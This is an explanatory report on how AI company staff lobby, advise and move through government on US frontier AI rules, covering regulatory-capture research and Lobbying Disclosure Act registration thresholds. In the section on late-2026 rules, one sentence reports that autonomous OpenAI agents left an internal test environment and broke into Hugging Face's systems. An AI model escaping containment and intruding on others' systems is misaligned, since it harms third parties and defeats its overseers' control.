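# Rules on lobbying and advocacy by AI developers' staff on frontier AI regulation

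## How AI company staff take part in making AI rules

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build them include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Legislators and officials in the United States are now writing rules for these companies, and the companies' staff take part at nearly every stage. They meet members of Congress, testify at hearings, sign open letters, sit on advisory bodies and move between company and government jobs. American law treats these activities differently. A meeting with a senator's aide may have to be disclosed in a public filing, while staff can sign an open letter without anyone's permission. An official who decides a matter affecting a company whose shares he owns may be committing a crime.

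### Frontier AI rules in late 2026

According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks (a developer's written plans for managing dangerous capabilities). The federal government has relied mostly on promises. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). They agreed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord creates no new legal requirements. On December 3, officials and the six companies met to set dates, with the auditors due by the end of the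 year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Officials can also act without a new statute. In June 2026 the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

In Congress, where Democrats won both chambers in November, the FRONTIER Act would make several of the voluntary promises mandatory. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments as requirements. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". It covers only developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, according to Broadband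 Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would remain in force.

AI companies hold much of the information a regulator would need to apply such a law. The developer knows how many operations a training run used and is usually the first to learn that a test has gone wrong. In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents left the closed environment of an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI acknowledged the episode, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

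Commentators disagree about how far governments should depend on AI companies when making rules, and Chalfant (2026) collected three views in *Debatable*. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said governments often do not know what questions to ask, and rules written without industry's knowledge of capabilities and testing could be actively harmful. Nathan Leamer, whose group Build American AI has ties to a political committee that backs the industry, called it a "dangerous fantasy" to regulate AI while keeping its builders at a distance. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, said AI companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author".

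Hauser still wants the government to collect as much information from companies as it can, so nobody in this exchange proposes excluding them. The disagreement is over whether company staff should only answer questions or also help choose the questions and draft the text. Chilukuri's point makes Hauser's distinction hard to maintain in practice, because if officials do not know what to ask, whoever briefs them will also end up framing the problem.

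### Four roles

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, spoke for his employer when he spent months pressing the Trump administration to allow chip sales to China. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An employee who speaks for the company has a salary, and often equity (shares in the company, or a right to them), that depends on how well the company does, as well as ordinary loyalty to colleagues. This interest is strong but visible, so Huang's listeners know whom he speaks for and can discount what he says.

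Employees who speak for themselves are harder to judge. In July 2026, 1,134 staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), it asked the US government for tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described it more bluntly, as a call to slow down. The signers' obvious motive is conviction, but they also have a financial stake. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to go public within a year, and the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimated that each is worth close to $1 trillion. A slowdown could cost the signers a good deal of money, which counts in favor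 of their sincerity.

Some skeptics have long dismissed talk of catastrophe as a way to advertise a product's power or to invite rules that favor the market leaders, as Ghaffary notes in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*. Experts quoted in the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were using the alarm to set the terms of their own oversight at a time when they needed new capital. That suspicion fits chief executives better than it fits Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who gave up his job in September 2026 and called for a pause. The Associated Press also observed that the companies' aims may not match his.

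Some AI company employees also advise the government, usually by serving on advisory committees. PYMNTS reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, was looking for candidates for the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee in July 2026. A company engineer who joins such a committee may owe the public independent advice while earning a salary that the advice could affect.

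A recent case comes close to this pattern, although it involves a board member rather than an employee. In September 2026 OpenAI named Paul Christiano, a safety researcher whom Ghaffary described as a US government adviser, to the board of its nonprofit. If his government work had already ended, he moved from government to OpenAI. If the two posts overlapped, he had duties to both at once. Christiano also said that week that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His statement suggests that a tie to a company does not guarantee a favorable opinion of it. Conflict-of-interest rules address the risk of bias because nobody can directly observe a person's motives.

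Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) describes two people who left government and now work at firms that lobby for technology companies. Tony Samp was the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus and now heads the AI policy practice at the law firm DLA Piper, whose lobbying clients include OpenAI. E. Stewart Jeffries was an antitrust counsel on the House Judiciary Committee for seven years, later worked for Google, and now runs a lobbying firm whose clients are Google, Amazon, Meta and Uber.

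Moves like these, in either direction between government and companies, are known as the revolving door. One concern is that officials who hope for a job at a company have a reason to treat it gently before they leave government. Another is that people who join government from a company may still own its shares, plan to return, or have friends among their former colleagues. These moves also transfer expertise. Clients of a former congressional aide pay for knowledge of AI law as well as connections to the relevant offices, and their bills don't list the two separately.

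### The basic terms

*Advocacy* is the broadest term and covers any attempt to win support for a policy, in public or in private. *Lobbying* is the narrower practice of approaching officials directly to influence their decisions. Federal law bases its duties on the "lobbying contact", a communication to a covered official on behalf of a client or employer about legislation, rules or policy, with listed exceptions. A *registered lobbyist* is a person whose paid work passes certain legal thresholds and who must therefore be named in public filings.

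*Representation* means speaking or acting before government on behalf of someone else, with or without pay. An engineer who signs an open letter in her own name engages in advocacy. If her employer sends her to a Senate office to explain why a clause in a bill would not work, she represents the employer, and the meeting may count as a lobbying contact even if her job title has nothing to do with policy.

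A *conflict of interest* is a private interest, financial or otherwise, that could bias a person's official judgment or advice. Huang had an enormous stake in chip exports but no conflict in this sense, because he, unlike the Commerce Department, did not owe the public impartial judgment on the matter. According to Lau and colleagues, House Democrats opened an investigation in November 2026 into whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had influenced his decisions about Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that department agents had investigated for suspected smuggling. A department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure.

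Governments can handle a conflict of interest in three ways once someone has identified it. *Recusal* means that the official leaves the matter to others. A *waiver* is written permission to work on the matter despite the conflict, usually because the government judges the interest too small to worry about or the person too useful to lose. A *cooling-off period* is a fixed time after a job change during which the law bars certain contacts or matters. It might stop a former official from lobbying old colleagues for a year, on the theory that favors and inside knowledge lose value with time.

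### Disclosure, restriction and exclusion

Disclosure rules let people act but require them to do so openly. Lobbying reports are the main example. Infobae reported that Anthropic's filing for the third quarter of 2026 listed the AI provisions of the Kids Online Safety Act, export controls in the AI Overwatch Act, the president's order renaming AI, and a bill on who pays for data centers' electricity. OpenAI's filing covered copyright, security testing of frontier models, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) adds that OpenAI contacted Congress, the White House, the Small Business Administration, and the Departments of Commerce and State. Such reports show which topics a company lobbied on and which institutions it contacted, but the law does not require the company to state which side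 it took or what its staff told officials. Disclosure is cheap and does not deprive the government of expertise, but it has an effect only if somebody reads the filings and challenges the company over them.

A restriction lets a person take part within limits. Recusal rules and cooling-off periods are restrictions, and so would be a rule that lets a company engineer brief an advisory panel on how a test works but not vote on whether the law should require it. The limits are hard to set because narrow ones are easy to evade and broad ones can leave an official with little to do. For example, someone who leaves a frontier AI company for a government AI office, and must stay out of everything that affects the former employer, may have to stay out of most of the office's work. Waivers are meant to relieve this problem, but each one weakens the restriction.

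Exclusion shuts a person out of a role altogether. For instance, a legislature could bar current employees of frontier developers from any body that drafts safety standards. This is the surest protection against divided loyalty, but it also loses the most knowledge, for the reasons Chilukuri gives. Exclusion suits committee seats, which no government has to give anyone, much better than it suits open letters, because a ban on employees' letters would conflict with the constitutional rights to speak and to petition.

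### What the companies spend

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together reported spending about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. That was 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

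POGO's total of $7.5 million is higher than the sum of the companies' own figures, which were $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. Infobae adds these up to $5.79 million and attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia reports under the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two use the lobbying statute's. That difference makes it hard to compare Nvidia with the others, but it does not explain why the three figures fall short of POGO's total. The evidence that spending is rising is stronger than the evidence for the exact amount. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) found that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and the third quarter was a record for all three companies.

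Older technology companies still spend more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). OpenAI first spent more than $1 million in a quarter this year, whereas Google regularly spends more than $3 million, according to UA.News. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026).

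More than a quarter of federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, according to a study by the consumer group Public Citizen described in *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put lobbying firms' income from AI-related work that year at almost $130 million. That figure probably overstates their income from AI lobbying, because firms do not have to split their income by issue and a client that mentions AI may be paying for other work too. Truthout found that groups concerned with AI risk and civil rights that lobby on national security typically spend in the low six figures a year, while a large defense company may spend millions.

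These totals don't show how much of the money was spent for or against regulation. POGO notes that company positions vary and that some companies favor more oversight, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic says it has called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI wants independent auditors to check the labs if the government will not regulate, according to the Associated Press. Companies that ask for rules still have an interest in which rules they get. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, has fought state AI laws one at a time and asked Connecticut's governor to veto one in May 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported. Some lobbying seeks government help rather than freedom from rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute,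 a research group critical of the industry, said the companies were lobbying for a supportive industrial policy as much as against regulation, according to PYMNTS.

A legislature that wanted to tighten the law would therefore have to decide which of these activities to restrict as conflicts of interest, which to allow only with disclosure, and which to leave alone. It would also have to decide whether a company's unpaid representatives should face the same rules as salaried ones. And it would need to know how well registration, recusal, waivers and waiting periods work in practice against regulatory capture, in which industry influence on policymakers leads to policy that harms the public interest.

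## What regulatory capture means and what evidence there is of it in AI policy

### From keeping rivals out to keeping rules weak

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that an industry usually acquires the regulation that governs it, and that this regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). In this model, established companies want strict rules, which look like a burden on the industry but protect its leading companies from competition. A company with lawyers and loyal customers can afford a license that takes two years and millions of dollars to get, while a newcomer often cannot.

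Later scholars added the opposite case, in which an industry weakens or prevents rules that would have protected the public. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) credits the political scientist Daniel Carpenter with this extension. In a 2006 review, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó described capture more broadly still, as the process by which special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms". Taken alone, that wording covers nearly all successful lobbying, including lobbying that improves a law. According to Wei and colleagues, most commentators on AI still use the word in Stigler's sense. Since not all do, two people who accuse OpenAI of capture may be making opposite complaints.

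Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as industry influence on policymakers that brings about a policy outcome against the public interest. If Congress writes a bad AI law in haste, with no company involved, the law is a failure but not capture. If Anthropic persuades a legislature to require incident reports, and the reports prevent accidents, Anthropic has influenced policy without capturing it. The definition is harder to apply when a company lobbies for a bad rule that lawmakers would have passed anyway. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) notes Carpenter's warning that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not establish capture.

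The condition about the public interest is difficult to apply because people disagree about what that interest is. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 goals, including innovation, competitiveness, legal certainty and community empowerment. Two people who agree on who lobbied whom may still disagree about whether the veto of an AI safety bill was capture, if one puts innovation first and the other puts safety first. The harmful outcome can also be weak enforcement, as when an agency goes easy on one company or lacks the money to enforce its rules at all.

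Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), as *Law Proofing the Future* summarizes it, argues that capture is more likely in AI because innovation is fast, companies know more than their regulators, and resources are concentrated in a few hands. Metcalf also expects powerful incumbents to exploit safety rules for economic or political advantage, according to Longterm Wiki's summary. These are reasons to expect capture, but they are not evidence that it has already happened.

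### What experts reported in early 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, most of them in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They asked each expert about the goals of regulation and the aims of the companies. Then they showed the expert a table of mechanisms, meaning channels through which industry can influence policy, and asked which ones mattered most in AI. The final version of that table has 15 mechanisms. These are the ones that came up most often, with donations for comparison:

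| Mechanism | Meaning | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems, data and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Taking part directly in policymaking, for example in meetings and hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information, sharing it selectively or misleading officials | 9 |
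| Donations and gifts | Giving money or favors to officials, their staff or their campaigns | 4 |

Companies set the agenda partly by acting before the government does. One expert thought that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (its safety framework) and similar voluntary promises had in effect set the agenda for regulation. The former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, where they have the advantage, and compared debating them to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

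On academic capture, several experts said that university researchers depend on companies for money and for the computing power needed to work on large models. As an example of information management, one expert noted that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

The revolving door came up less often, in seven interviews at most, and the experts disagreed about its importance. Some did not consider it a major problem yet, while others expected it to become one once AI rules were in force. Most did not think industry had captured US AI policy, but many worried about how much influence industry had.

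These counts record informed opinion in early 2024. They show in how many interviews a mechanism came up, not how well it works. Outsiders can easily notice agenda-setting because it happens largely in public, whereas private threats, which none of the experts reported, would have few witnesses. The table probably prompted some answers too. By leaving out company staff, the researchers avoided self-serving testimony but also lost the people who know what companies asked for and failed to get. The experts were also partly guessing about the future, because no government in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI.

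### What companies put in writing

Public comments let researchers check one mechanism of capture more directly. Before a US federal agency issues a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, invite written comments and consider them. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that well-resourced participants gain an advantage from the sheer volume of technical material they submit. She calls this information capture.

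Tran and colleagues looked for signs of this in 40 federal dockets on AI from ten agencies. A docket holds the documents and comments for one proposed rule or request for information. They started with 13,698 comments and had 2,664 left after removing duplicates from mass campaigns and anything shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals.

They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract every sentence that cited a source, along with the source. To check the model, they marked up 101 comments by hand. The model scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on a scale where 1 means it found every citation and invented none. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal citations, government resources and websites. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length, differences between dockets, and organizations that commented more than once.

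A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. At the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many, civil society groups 2.3 times and government bodies 2.2 times. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited two-thirds more than businesses did and relied more on legal sources. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses.

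If companies were using comments to overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, the pattern should be the opposite. Tran and colleagues therefore find little support for the idea that comments alone lead to information capture. They also think these sparse citations conflict with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy.

The study does not test whether companies get the rules they want, because many of the dockets have not led to any regulation that could be compared with the comments. Its "business" category also covers every kind of firm, and a few frontier developers could behave quite differently from the average. More fundamentally, a company's most valuable knowledge may have no citation. A developer that describes its own unpublished test results gives an agency something no university can, yet a count of sources would miss it. The researchers also left out reports attached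 to comments, where a company might well put its technical material.

Self-citation depended more on the organization than on the sector. Of the 779 commenters, 38 produced 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work, and those 38 included 13 civil society groups and ten businesses. An agency worried about one-sided evidence would do better to watch for heavy self-citers than to discount every company's comment.

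Studies of federal rules generally disagree about how much comments affect them. Tran and colleagues cite several studies in which businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's 2026 analysis of 854 rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies often acknowledge a comment to protect the rule in court, so even a comment an agency discusses at length may have changed nothing.

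### The comparison with tobacco, drugs and oil

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked at a much wider range of conduct in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. They compiled a list of 27 mechanisms of capture from earlier research on the tobacco, drug and oil industries and from reports about AI. They then searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms and found 249 instances, ten of which involved the revolving door. Some of the parallels with the earlier industries are close. For example, drug companies have funded think tanks and patient groups, and AI companies fund academic research and the conferences where researchers discuss the harms of AI.

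The numbers depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles they drew from a collection that experts had assembled while discussing capture, but in 3% of the 75 they found through a systematic search of Reuters coverage. The revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. Two people labeled each article and settled their disagreements by discussion. Before that discussion, they agreed completely on only 21 articles and had no mechanism in common on 35.

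The list is also broad, as it includes hyping a technology and complaining about unfair rules, whether or not any policy changed as a result. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, most of these instances are attempts at influence, and would count as capture only if they succeeded and left the public worse off. Birhane and colleagues call their study descriptive and say that it does not measure how much capture occurs.

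The comparison with tobacco is therefore good evidence about tactics but weaker evidence about results. It is persuasive largely because scientists independently established that smoking harms people. The equivalent for AI would be evidence that a rule the companies defeated would have prevented a particular harm. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that the researchers also draw practical lessons from those industries, including binding rules for dealings between government and industry.

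### Two opposed accusations

Critics accuse AI companies of blocking regulation, and the leading companies of also seeking regulation that would burden smaller rivals. Most of the experts in the 2024 interviews were worried about the blocking, which they feared would lead to rules that were too weak or no rules at all. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes a swift campaign to portray AI regulation as needless bureaucracy. Birhane and colleagues found that the most common justification in their sample was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 of the 100 articles.

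A European example shows how hard it is to establish that lobbying led to capture. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) recounts that Google asked the EU in 2021 to put open-source software outside the scope of its AI Act. The final Act contains an open-source exemption. Google tried to influence the law, but the sequence of events does not show that its request caused the exemption. It is also uncertain whether the exemption does harm, since it does not extend to high-risk systems and presumably helps small developers as well as Google.

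Yew and Judge's more original argument is that companies present their safety tests as rigorous when they publish voluntary safety policies, but as immature when a legislature proposes binding rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the immaturity of testing as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early" when California was considering a safety bill called SB 1047 in 2024. Both descriptions can be true, because a test may be good enough to guide a company that can revise its policy next month but too unreliable to write into a statute. But both support the conclusion that companies should govern themselves for now, which is a reason to want a second opinion from someone who doesn't work for an AI company.

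Three states have since passed laws that cover safety frameworks, so the argument did not permanently prevent binding rules. The companies were already writing such frameworks voluntarily. The former congressional staffer interviewed in 2024 thought that large companies may want the law to copy what they already do, because this costs them little and forces competitors to match it. A safety-framework law could therefore support either accusation, since critics who think the frameworks are weak will see a diluted rule and startups that have to write one will see a barrier.

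Competition with China has strengthened the accusation about rivals. OpenAI supports a push in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. OpenAI and Anthropic have also warned officials about Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. These models are cheaper, and a September 2026 Mozilla report put them only about four months behind the leading closed American models. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, called the timing of the calls for a slower pace "very suspicious". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

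Both also think the companies' fears are genuine. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, explains such alliances with the theory of Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales out of conviction, and bootleggers supported them because the bans increased their own sales. In AI, the institute sees safety advocates as the Baptists.

A selfish motive is not enough for capture, however. A restriction on open-weight models that enriched OpenAI would meet the definition only if it left the public worse off, for instance through higher prices with no gain in safety. The public might not be worse off if the restriction reduced misuse. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that people can remove open models' refusals to answer harmful requests, and that misuse is hard to prevent once the modified versions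 are public.

The accusation fits the main domestic proposal less well. The FRONTIER Act's training-compute threshold exempts most of the small companies that the bill might otherwise hurt. Only three of the 2024 interviews discussed using AI policy against competitors, and two of those experts doubted it. One said that AI developers had yet to make a commercial success of their products, but that no longer holds now that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public. The other said that regulatory barriers don't matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Cheap open-weight models weaken that argument, because companies have more to gain from regulation that keeps rivals out if they can no longer rely on high costs to do so.

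Some of those who warn of regulatory capture have interests of their own. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies that warn of capture when it suits them, and cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has promised money to candidates who share its opposition to what it calls misguided regulation. Other industries would also press a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, health care, finance, law and the media among the established interests that AI threatens. A rule that protected lawyers from competition with AI, at their clients' expense, would be capture in Stigler's original sense, by the legal profession rather than the AI industry.

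### Whether regulators can do without the industry

Leamer, of the industry-aligned group Build American AI, told Chalfant that keeping companies at a distance to avoid capture would produce "ignorant policy" and rules that are obsolete before they take effect. Chilukuri, the think-tank analyst who doubts that officials know what to ask, agrees that government needs the industry, but says the campaign finance system and the revolving door undermine the trust that cooperation requires.

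Hauser of the Revolving Door Project says companies should be regulated but should not write the rules. He argues that if a corporation exists to enrich its shareholders, nobody should expect it to act in the public interest, especially in an industry whose largest shareholders are often foreign sovereign wealth funds or oligarchs. This argument gives more reason to distrust a company's recommendations than to distrust the facts it provides.

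In practice, expertise and advocacy for an employer arrive together. The former congressional staffer described a hearing at which former senior officials, by then working for a cryptocurrency exchange, mixed real expertise with points that suited their employer. A legislator who knows little about the subject cannot easily tell which is which. The staffer also observed that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. Leamer would presumably count that as a success, but Hauser might call it capture if the expert's salary comes from industry, as it does for some congressional staff. Deciding between these views requires knowing whether the extreme proposal was a bad idea.

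The results of Tran and colleagues narrow the argument from expertise. An agency that wants to know what the research literature contains can ask universities, which cite far more of it than companies do. Only the companies have inside knowledge, such as the results of unpublished tests and the details of accidents. A law can compel them to report this information, as the FRONTIER Act would for incidents, without giving them any part in drafting the law. Officials still have to know what to demand, so Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise inside government. They also want people from outside the industry to have access before anyone drafts a bill.

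## When company staff must register as lobbyists

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 is the main federal law on lobbying by companies. Straus (2015), in *The Lobbying Disclosure Act at 20*, writes that the law relies on disclosure because a ban on lobbying would infringe the right to petition the government. Congress tightened the law in 2007, partly by measuring a person's lobbying over three months instead of six.

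### The four conditions

For staff who lobby for their own employer, the duty to register falls on the company, not on the individual. The company must register when all of these are true:

1. It pays an employee, in money or in some other form, for work that includes lobbying.
2. That employee makes more than one lobbying contact.
3. Lobbying takes up at least 20% of the same employee's working time over a three-month period.
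4. The company spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter.

An outside lobbying firm faces the same test for each client, except that the income threshold is $3,500 per quarter from that client. Both amounts took effect in January 2025 and will next be adjusted for inflation on January 1, 2029, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements*.

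Payment for lobbying can take the form of equity. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) gives the example of a firm that has to register after accepting stock options worth $4,500 from a client. An AI startup that pays an adviser in equity to lobby is therefore paying for lobbying, just as if it had paid cash. A firm does not have to register for a pro bono client, because the client's payments never reach the money threshold. If the firm registers anyway, it has to keep filing reports until it formally ends the registration. A retired AI executive who lobbied senators every day for a nonprofit without pay would not appear on the register.

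The contact condition is easy to meet because it requires only two contacts. Two phone calls to different officials about the same bill on the same day count as two, and the second contact can come in a later quarter than the first.

The time condition excludes many more people, even though research, planning and drafting count toward it, along with meetings, if the employee intends the work for use in lobbying contacts. The same person has to meet both conditions. In another of the guidance's examples, a lawyer spends 15% of her time for a client on lobbying and talks to officials, while her colleague spends 25% and talks to none. Neither is a lobbyist, so their firm does not have to register, however much the client pays. An AI company could divide the work the same way, with one employee writing the briefing papers and another delivering them.

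A company must register within 45 days of hiring someone to make more than one contact and spend the required time on lobbying, or of a second contact by an employee who meets the time condition, whichever comes first. For example, if an engineer who spends a quarter of her time on a bill calls a congressman in June and follows up on August 5, her employer has until September 19 to register.

### Which officials and communications count

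A lobbying contact can concern federal contracts, licenses or nominations that need Senate confirmation, as well as legislation, rules and policy. The Act defines "covered officials" differently for Congress and the executive branch. In Congress, they include all members and the staff of members, committees and the leadership. In the executive branch, they include the president and vice president, White House staff, holders of top posts on the Executive Schedule pay scale, generals and admirals, and Schedule C employees, who are political appointees in confidential or policy roles. Career members of the Senior Executive Service, who manage much of the government's daily work, are not covered unless they fit one of those categories. The definition therefore includes a junior Senate aide but usually not the career scientist in charge of a federal testing program.

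Companies cannot always tell which officials the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) covers. Cabinet secretaries are clearly covered, but the pay levels of lower-ranking appointees and the current names of Schedule C staff have been hard to find, according to *OPM's New PLUM Website Facilitates LDA Reporting*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A lobbyist can ask an official's office whether the official is covered, and the office must answer.

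The statute, reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *Definitions*, lists 19 exceptions. The ones that matter most to AI company staff cover testimony to a congressional committee, participation in a formal federal advisory committee, written comments in a public proceeding, speeches and articles, protected disclosures by whistleblowers, and anything the government compels a company to provide.

Most of these exempt communications leave some public record, so a lobbying report would add little. Written answers to an official's request for specific information are also exempt, though they may never become public. If a Senate aide asks a researcher at OpenAI how to define a frontier model, her reply by email is not a lobbying contact, but the same answer by phone probably is. This exception helps officials who know what to ask, but it also helps a company that can persuade an office to request what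 the company already wanted to send.

An exempt communication can still count toward the 20% of working time if it supports a later lobbying contact. For example, a call to ask about the status of a bill is exempt, but the time spent on it counts if the caller needs the answer for next week's meeting with a senator.

### Three employees of one company

Suppose an AI company has three people who deal with the federal government. A full-time employee works about 520 hours in a quarter, so the 20% threshold is 104 hours. The costs below are based on assumed quarterly pay and benefits of $75,000 for the policy lead, $150,000 for the safety researcher and $250,000 for the chief executive, who also spends $2,500 on travel.

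| Employee | Lobbying in the quarter | Share of time | Cost | Named as a lobbyist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy lead | 156 hours, with frequent calls to congressional staff | 30% | $22,500 | Yes |
| Safety researcher | 52 hours, with four briefings for senators | 10% | $15,000 | No |
| Chief executive | 21 hours, with three meetings with senators and a cabinet secretary | 4% | $12,500 | No |

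The policy lead meets the conditions on pay, contacts and time, and the company spends more than $16,000, so it must register and name her. It must also report the cost of everyone's lobbying, which comes to $50,000. The researcher and the chief executive may well be the people the senators remember, and their work accounts for more than half of that sum, but the report does not name them or break down the cost.

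If the policy lead resigned and the company did not replace her, it would still spend $27,500 a quarter on lobbying but would not have to register, because no employee would meet the legal definition of a lobbyist. If it hired an outside firm to do her job, the firm would register, name its own lobbyists and report its fee, but the company would file nothing about the briefings or the chief executive's meetings.

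The researcher could cross the threshold during a busy period. Three weeks of full-time work on an amendment would be 120 hours, or 23% of her working time that quarter, and the company would have to name her in its next report. The law is therefore reasonably good at identifying people who work hard on one bill, but it misses those who can make their case to a senator in an hour.

### What the filings contain and who checks them

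A registered company must file a report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. The report lists the issues it lobbied on, the institutions it contacted, its lobbyists, and its total lobbying spending to the nearest $10,000. A bill number alone is not enough to describe an issue, because a reader should be able to understand the issue from the report itself. When a company names a new lobbyist, it must also disclose any covered government post that person held in the previous 20 years. The report does not name the officials lobbyists met or give meeting dates.

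Each named lobbyist must also file a personal report twice a year on political contributions, including any that total $200 or more to a federal candidate. The chief executive in the example would not have to file one, but his donations would still appear in federal election records.

Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying, which covers fewer executive-branch officials but requires companies that choose it to count spending on state lobbying and campaigns to mobilize the public. Nvidia's spending total may therefore include state lobbying that OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals leave out.

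The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House receive the filings and ask for corrections, but they cannot enforce the law. If a lobbyist does not respond properly within 60 days, the two offices refer the case to the US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia. A knowing violation can bring a civil fine of up to $200,000, and a knowing and corrupt violation can bring up to five years in prison.

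The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, checks a sample of lobbying filings every year. Its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) examined 101 quarterly reports. It estimated that lobbyists could document the income or spending they declared in 94% of all quarterly reports, but that 22% may not have properly disclosed a lobbyist's earlier government job, which readers need to know to trace moves between government and lobbying.

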